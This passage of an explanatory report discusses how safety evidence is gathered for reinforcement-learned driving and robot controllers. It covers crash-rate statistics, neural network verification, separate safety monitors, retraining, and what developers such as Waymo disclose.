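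Counting events such as hard braking is a less reliable test of safety if the controller was trained with a constraint on those same events. A policy with a limit on hard braking can meet it by braking too gently in emergencies, which lowers the count but increases the danger. Assessors should therefore prefer events that played no part in training, or at least check the events they count against simulated collisions.

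Minor injuries are a more direct measure than braking, and they are far more common than deaths. American drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a controller matches that rate would take about 3.9 million miles without an injury. A large fleet could drive that far, but injuries can fall without deaths falling too.

### Proving what a network will do

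Formal verification is meant to replace test miles with a proof that covers every state in a chosen range. The usual method computes bounds on a neural network's output and splits the range when the bounds are too loose.

Suppose a small network adds the outputs of two units. One returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −x. The input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the sum must stay below 1.5. Each unit can output up to 1, so a simple bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove that the sum stays below 1.5. If the program splits the range at zero, one of the units outputs zero throughout each half, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof succeeds.

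A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping lines as bounds, which are tighter than fixed ranges because they reflect how each unit depends on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) that the verifier can process tens of thousands of subdivisions at once on a graphics processor. Older general-purpose solvers make little use of such hardware and scale poorly.

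#### The controller and the machine together

A bound on one output does not show that a car stays safe, because each action changes the next state. The verifier has to enclose every state that the car could reach, then every state it could reach from those, and so on. Small overestimates build up until the enclosure overlaps an unsafe state that the car could never reach.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) bounds the controller and the machine's motion together to reduce this problem. Its program, CLIPPER, produced results for 10 of 12 standard test problems. It proved the required property in six and calculated the reachable states in the other four, where the property does not hold. The table shows some of the controllers.

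| Problem | Hidden units in the controller | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | About 100, in layers of 20 | 5 seconds | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Stabilising a cart | 300, in three layers | 20 seconds | Proved in 0.7 seconds |
| Steering a simple car model to a goal | 500, in one layer | 10 seconds | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Docking a spacecraft | 512, in two layers | 40 seconds | Not proved |

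Apart from the cruise-control network, these are the largest controllers in Akinwande and colleagues' test set. A VLA, by comparison, can have billions of parameters. Size is only part of the difficulty. CLIPPER failed on a drone controller with just 192 hidden units and a 12-dimensional state. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) also name both large state spaces and deeper networks as obstacles to exact verification.

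The proofs cover narrow conditions. In the cruise-control problem, the car with the learned controller starts at 30.0 to 30.2 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind a car that then slows down. The proof shows that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The proof doesn't cover another car cutting in.

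Akinwande and colleagues also tested an emergency braking controller that works from images. A small generative network replaced the camera, producing an image for each distance to a stopped obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, leaving more than a quarter of all cells undecided. Most of the progress apparently came from a simple calculation showing that drag alone would stop the car in time, which required no analysis of the network. The safety proofs apply only to the generated images, so they don't cover real camera conditions such as rain on the lens.

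#### How far to trust the proof

An assessor also has to trust the verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call network verification an open problem. Their competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. They also had to tighten the rules for counterexamples, which are inputs that break the required property. Because computers round their calculations, a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid in one program and invalid in another. A developer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs.

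Some researchers train the controller to be easier to verify. Harapanahalli and Coogan train it together with a certificate, a mathematical function that a program can use to prove that the controlled machine behaves as required. The assessor can then check the certificate without considering how training produced it. Training with an expected-cost budget produces a network and a record of its measured costs, but no comparable certificate.

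### Why assessors prefer a separate safety function

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by putting a small safety function between the policy and the machine, such as a monitor that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. Engineers can specify it in a few formulas, test every branch of its code and run it on hardware with a known failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) includes a template for this arrangement, in which a safety monitor supervises a system with at least one machine-learning component.

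The safety function can also be tested much faster than the whole car. Suppose a driving policy proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 miles, and the safety function fails to stop 1 in 100,000 of them. A dangerous action then gets through about once every 100 million miles. By the same rule of three, an assessor can confirm the safety function's failure rate with 300,000 test demands and no failures. A test bench can generate that many in days, whereas confirming the combined rate by driving the whole car would take hundreds of millions of miles.

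This calculation is valid only if the safety function and the policy fail independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same camera. An assessor will therefore ask whether they use separate sensors before asking how the policy was trained.

In a cautious safety case, engineers assume that the policy may propose a dangerous action at any moment. They then rely entirely on the safety function to show that the system is safe enough, and they don't count a constraint used in training as evidence, however well it worked.

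### The case for crediting constrained training

Supporters of constrained training can reply that this assumption ignores useful evidence. If training reduces dangerous proposals from one per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000, and the safety function is as reliable as before, a tenth as many get through. Interventions also carry risks, since a car that brakes sharply can be hit from behind.

The rate at which the safety function intervenes is also easy to measure. If a car drives 30,000 miles without an intervention, an assessor can be 95% confident that interventions occur less than once per 10,000 miles. The developer could cite this measured rate as evidence without asking anyone to trust the training algorithm.

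Constrained training can reduce how often a policy proposes dangerous actions without reducing the number that the safety function misses. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 dangerous proposals per million miles, 10 of them because of vehicles that neither the policy nor the safety function can detect. If training removes 900 of the others, dangerous proposals fall by 90%, but the same 10 still get through. To credit training with making the system safer, a developer would have to show that it also reduces the cases the safety function handles badly, which can't be determined from a count of total interventions.

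There is little direct evidence on whether constrained training affects how often a policy triggers a certified safety function, and no published study appears to compare constrained and unconstrained policies on this measure. Constrained training alone did not keep the H1 humanoid within its torque limits, though.

There also appears to be no published safety case that gives credit for constrained training. The closest examples rely on other evidence:

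- Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a full safety case for a machine-learning component in an emergency braking system. The component detects pedestrians and doesn't choose the car's actions.
- A 2024 safety case covers a reinforcement-learning component on the QCar, a small research vehicle. As Imrie and colleagues describe it, the work focuses on hazard analysis, safety requirements and validation after deployment.
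- *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* (2025) presents a framework tried on three applications in small vehicles, and notes that the uncertainty of reinforcement learning makes safety cases hard to construct.

Constrained training could matter most where no separate safety function can ensure safety. For example, a monitor can't keep a humanoid upright by cutting its power, so the policy itself has to be reliable. Such policies are also the hardest to verify, because balance involves many joints, repeated contact with the ground and a long sequence of decisions.

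### What happens after retraining

Test miles count as evidence only for the system that drove them. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and receives a new policy every month. Even if no one dies, a month's miles show only that the version's death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the 2025 average. Adding up the miles of several versions assumes that they are equally safe. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees that such assumptions of constancy are normally wrong.

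The same contributor suggests asking how much the driving should change what an assessor already believes. Suppose that, after design reviews and simulation, an assessor sees a 90% chance that a new policy is ten times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that it is ten times more dangerous. After 20 million miles without a death, the assessor can be almost 99% sure that it is the safer one. The same miles would do little to rule out a policy that is only 20% more dangerous than human drivers, because it would probably also have driven them without a death.

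Evidence that a policy is safe doesn't carry over when the policy is retrained with the same cost budget, because the new policy may have the same average cost but fail in different places. Under *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that Imrie and colleagues adapted, some findings send developers back to earlier stages such as data collection or training. According to Imrie and colleagues, Bragg and Habli argue in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that traditional assurance is inadequate for systems that keep learning in use, and call for continuous monitoring and safe ways to switch to a fallback.

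The work needed to show that a retrained policy is safe depends on the type of evidence. Engineers can rerun a simulated test suite overnight and repeat a proof that takes 0.5 seconds, although the proof may fail for the new network. They have to accumulate road miles again from zero. Tests of a separate safety function remain valid as long as its code, hardware and sensors stay the same, so a company that updates its policy every month has a strong practical reason to keep such a function.

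## What deployed vehicles and robots use

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning and checks the resulting plans with separate software on the car. In describing the training, Waymo mentions penalties but no cost budget. Other developers have published less about their production systems, and much of the evidence comes from research models that may differ from the software they sell.

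### Waymo's training and its onboard check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving model trains in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A second model, the Critic, evaluates its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic identifies poor driving in records from the real fleet, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train the driving model on.

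The decision to release a new version is separate from training. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) introduces twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it updates safety-relevant software, enters a new area or changes the vehicle.

Waymo's vehicles use a run-time filter on the road. According to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a validation layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision.

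Waymo describes its validation layer as an AI-based system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and doesn't explain which checks are fixed formulas and which are learned. This differs from the small, formula-based safety function that assessors find easiest to approve. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but in the 2025 description the same underlying model generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If that model fails to detect a cyclist, the check could fail too, unless it has another source of information.

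Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors add risk by relying on a single "end-to-end" system, which turns sensor data directly into driving. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the argument for a second check can be judged separately from that interest.

### Tesla, Wayve, Nvidia and Horizon Robotics

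In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, presented a learned simulator and named reinforcement learning as one of its uses. He described what the simulator can do but gave no reward function or cost budget that would show how Tesla's production software weighs a collision against a slow journey.

Wayve's 2018 road experiment is well documented and relied on a safety driver for protection. The company later published work on GAIA-2, a model that generates driving video, including rare and dangerous situations for training and testing. That work doesn't establish how Wayve trains the system it supplies to carmakers.

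In 2025, Nvidia's researchers described Alpamayo-R1, a model that generates written explanations of its driving decisions. They first trained it on human driving, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that included a collision penalty. For production cars, Nvidia has announced a conventional safety system that runs alongside its end-to-end software.

In China, researchers at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips and driving software, and Huazhong University of Science and Technology published RAD in 2025. They trained a driving policy in streets reconstructed by Gaussian splatting, penalizing it for hitting vehicles or fixed objects and for straying from the human driver's path. They reported that in simulation it had about a third as many collisions as a policy trained by imitation alone. The paper doesn't show that Horizon's customers use this policy.

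| Developer | Evidence of reinforcement learning | How safety enters |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Company's account of its production training | Penalties in training; separate check on the car |
| Tesla | Announced use of a learned simulator | Not given in the announcement |
| Wayve | 2018 road experiment | Safety driver in 2018; unclear for current products |
| Nvidia | Published research model | Collision penalty; separate safety system announced for production cars |
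| Horizon Robotics | Published research model | Collision penalties |

### Imitate, refine, then check

Research papers explain the common recipe in more detail:

1. A network learns to copy recorded human driving.
2. For the same scene, it proposes several plans. A simulator or scoring program rates each one and penalises collisions.
3. Training makes the better plans more likely. A further penalty keeps the network close to the version that learned from people.
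4. On the car, separate software checks the chosen plan.

Many papers handle the second and third steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each plan with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four plans receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the last because of a collision. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70. Training moves the network towards the first three plans and strongly away from the fourth.

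*FocusDrive* (2026) uses a reward that combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The reward in *WorldRFT* (2025) is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The size of this penalty doesn't affect the advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. If one plan in four collides, its advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. If no plan collides, all the advantages are zero and the network learns nothing about safety from that scene.

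*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) sets a plan's reward to its rate of progress if it avoids a collision and to −1 if it collides. The reward omits other terms because too many complicate training. But a plan that makes full progress and collides 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same reward as a plan that makes 80% of the progress and never collides. That tradeoff would be unacceptable on a road, so the method also trains a collision critic, which checks each proposed movement and prompts the planner to correct risky ones.

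The length of the simulation also affects which crashes are penalized. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) starts from moments when a human driver had to take over, which concentrates training on situations the model handled badly. It reconstructs each scene and simulates the next 2 seconds. If a car needs 5 seconds to stop, a crash can already be unavoidable when the simulation ends, yet there is no collision penalty because the crash hasn't happened yet.

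#### Waymo's 2022 study

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, carried out what they believed was the first large study to combine imitation and reinforcement learning on real human driving data. The team, mostly from Waymo and Google, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their policy maximises:

expected total reward + λ × how likely the policy is to choose the human driver's actions

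Here λ is a fixed weight on imitation, not a Lagrange multiplier. The reward covers only safety. It falls when the car comes within 1 metre of another vehicle or the road edge, so a gap of 0.4 metres lowers it by 0.6. The policy learns everything else by imitation, including when to go and how to take a bend.

A separate model picked out the segments most likely to end in a collision or near miss, and all the methods did best when they trained on the hardest tenth. In the most difficult test scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. It also had fewer failures than reinforcement learning alone, which swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

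This is good evidence that penalties can improve an imitation-trained policy in rare situations. Lu and colleagues tested no constraints, so their results don't show how penalties compare with them. The other vehicles also replayed their recorded movements and could not react. The researchers left a rule-based fallback layer for future work, whereas the fleet now runs with a validation layer.

*DriveDPO* (2025) links this method to later systems that use reinforcement learning to refine driving models, and *SimWAM* (2026) lists several more, including some built on vision-language-action models.

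### Learning by driving among copies

In 2025, Apple's researchers introduced Gigaflow, a fast simulator in which the same learning policy drives every vehicle. With this method, called self-play, the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The policy learned without human driving data, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. But in that test the policy drove among copies of itself, which can share habits that people don't have. If every copy passes an obstacle on the left, two copies never get in each other's way there, but a human driver might pass on the right.

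Later papers identify further obstacles to using such a policy on a road:

- *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as a main challenge, since a policy that maximises reward can be unpredictable to the people around it.
- *TerraZero* (2026) objects that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all its vehicles the same dynamics.
- *Pictura* (2026) points out that the simulated drivers receive exact information about the scene that onboard sensors can hardly supply.

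*Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) address the last problem by rendering simple images of the road fast enough for self-play. The images lack realistic textures and lighting, so images from a real camera still differ from those the policy was trained on.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with open software and eventually drive in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not perform as well as Gigaflow's.

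*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows how much map variety matters. The table gives results for policies trained without human data and tested among simulated drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

| Maps used in training | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
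| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

At-fault collisions stopped falling beyond 10,000 maps. With only 100 maps, 30 minutes of human demonstrations cut the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while 3 hours cut it only to 21.8%. Even the best of these rates is far too high for public roads, although the test scenarios may be harder than ordinary driving.

### The safety record of a driverless fleet

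Waymo reports that its vehicles drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
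|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and calculates human crash rates from police records. The human rates cover passenger vehicles in the same areas, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

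With only three serious crashes, chance could noticeably affect the estimated reduction. If the human figure of 58 is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show how much the fleet reduces deaths alone, even though the distance driven is close to the 272 million death-free miles calculated earlier.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, a much smaller improvement. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its software can do less to prevent another driver from hitting its car from behind.

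*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The researchers read crash reports from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Per mile, it had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

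Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. According to the abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because they don't disclose how far their vehicles drive without a person in control.

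Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and minor incidents. These are fair objections to the claim that Waymo's software is better than a careful driver in a new car, but weaker ones to the claim that the fleet injures fewer people than the traffic it replaces.

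Waymo's crash figures are not evidence for or against constrained training. Its cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps, onboard checks and choice of roads, as well as in how the policy learned, and the figures reflect all of these differences together. A useful test would be to train the same network twice, once with fixed penalties and once with a cost budget, and compare how often the validation layer rejects each one's plans. Waymo could run that test in simulation.

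### Arms in factories and warehouses

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* that factory and logistics robots have traditionally followed fixed programs. Their survey of robots that follow instructions finds that safety remains largely unresolved in general-purpose models. Factories can still use learned policies because the surrounding equipment doesn't depend on them.

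In a typical cell, a fence with a locked gate keeps people away from the arm. Where people need access, laser scanners monitor the floor. For the arm in the earlier separation example, an engineer could set the system to slow the arm to 0.5 metres per second before anyone comes within 1.45 metres, and to stop it before anyone comes within 0.93 metres. A separate safety controller enforces both limits, and an emergency-stop button overrides everything else. The policy chooses where the arm should go, but it can't raise the speed limit or cancel a stop. In the factory robot described earlier, the speed near people was also set outside the learned policy.

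These protections do much less for the workpiece than for people. A scanner stops the arm when someone approaches, but not when the gripper crushes a part. This is one reason force limits and learned caution remain useful inside a fence.

#### Learning on real arms without a cost budget

Reinforcement learning on physical robot arms has also worked well without a formal constraint in training. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. The robot learns from these corrections and its own attempts. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it succeeded nearly every time on most of its tasks, such as fitting computer parts.

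The reward was based on success, while the group's low-level controller protected the arm. The controller treats the arm as if a spring were pulling it towards the policy's target, and limits how far away that target can be. The spring's maximum force is its stiffness multiplied by this maximum distance, so 1,000 newtons per metre and 1 centimetre give a limit of 10 newtons, excluding damping. This limit applies at every step, and the policy doesn't have to learn it.

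Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used a similar mixture of practice and human correction in 2025 to improve a vision-language-action model called π*0.6. The model learned from whether attempts succeeded and how long they took. The company reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. Such results show that robots can learn useful skills on hardware without a cost budget, but they don't measure how safe the robot would be with nobody ready to intervene.

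*Beyond Imitation* (2026) applies the driving method to robot navigation. A policy trained by imitation proposes 16 paths, and a program places each one on a map built from the current depth image. The collision term is −5 times the share of points on the path that fall inside an obstacle, so a path with a tenth of its points in a wall loses 0.5. The program scores the paths without the robot following them, so the robot can learn without crashing. However, obstacles missing from the depth image don't lower a path's score.

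### Humanoids in pilot use

In humanoids, the learned parts are more clearly separate from the protective ones. Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved plastic boxes in a warehouse in Georgia, USA, since 2024, in an area separated from people. Agility has described a whole-body controller, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, that keeps the robot balanced while it reaches and carries.

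In 2025, Agility Robotics announced an emergency stop and a separate safety controller for its two-legged robot, Digit. They include what standards call a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. Digit has to keep its balance throughout the stop, so its learned controller or a conventional substitute has to keep working. Keeping people out of the area protects them if that controller fails.

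That separation also limits what the pilots can show, because a robot that never works near people can have a perfect record without providing any evidence of how it would behave beside them. Counts of boxes moved or hours worked measure reliability and may be little help in estimating the force of a fall.

### Why constraint-based training plays a small visible role

Tuned penalties may be good enough. Lu and colleagues obtained a large improvement with a simple reward, and in Leng and colleagues' intersection test a Lagrange multiplier beat a hand-set penalty by only about one percentage point. A large company can also train a policy, measure its collision rate in simulation, and raise the penalty if the rate fails the company's acceptance criteria. A multiplier makes the same kind of adjustment automatically, using a preset limit on the safety cost. The case for tuned penalties is less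 convincing for robots that handle objects. On SafeVLA's Fetch task, training with a multiplier resulted in less than half the safety cost of training with a fixed penalty.

Developers also rely mostly on separate safety layers to show that a system is safe, since assessors can approve these layers without trusting the training. A developer who must build such a layer anyway gains less from a limit on average cost. This explanation has the most direct support, because the layers exist and standards for factory robots require them. It applies less well to balance in humanoid robots.

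Constrained training is also less proven at scale. Lu and colleagues had 6.4 million segments of recorded driving to train on, whereas Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained their constrained policies on 5,000 scenarios from each of two datasets. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, find that PPO and SAC dominate recent work. Neither has a cost limit in its standard form, so an engineer who wants one has to add and tune it.

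A realistic budget would also take many simulated miles to measure. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A program would have to simulate 48 million miles to see about ten such crashes before each change to the multiplier, so 20 billion simulated miles would allow only about 400 changes. Oversampling dangerous encounters could reduce the mileage needed, as it does in testing.

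Finally, companies may use constraints without publishing them. Waymo's reference to "rewards or penalties" would be accurate whether its engineers fixed the penalties or a program adjusted them to meet a budget. Research papers can't settle the question, because they describe what a team tried, which isn't necessarily what its employer shipped. Constraints have a small role in the public record, but they could have a larger one in deployed systems, particularly for quantities such as jerk or joint torque, where a budget is easy to measure and a company has little reason to advertise it.
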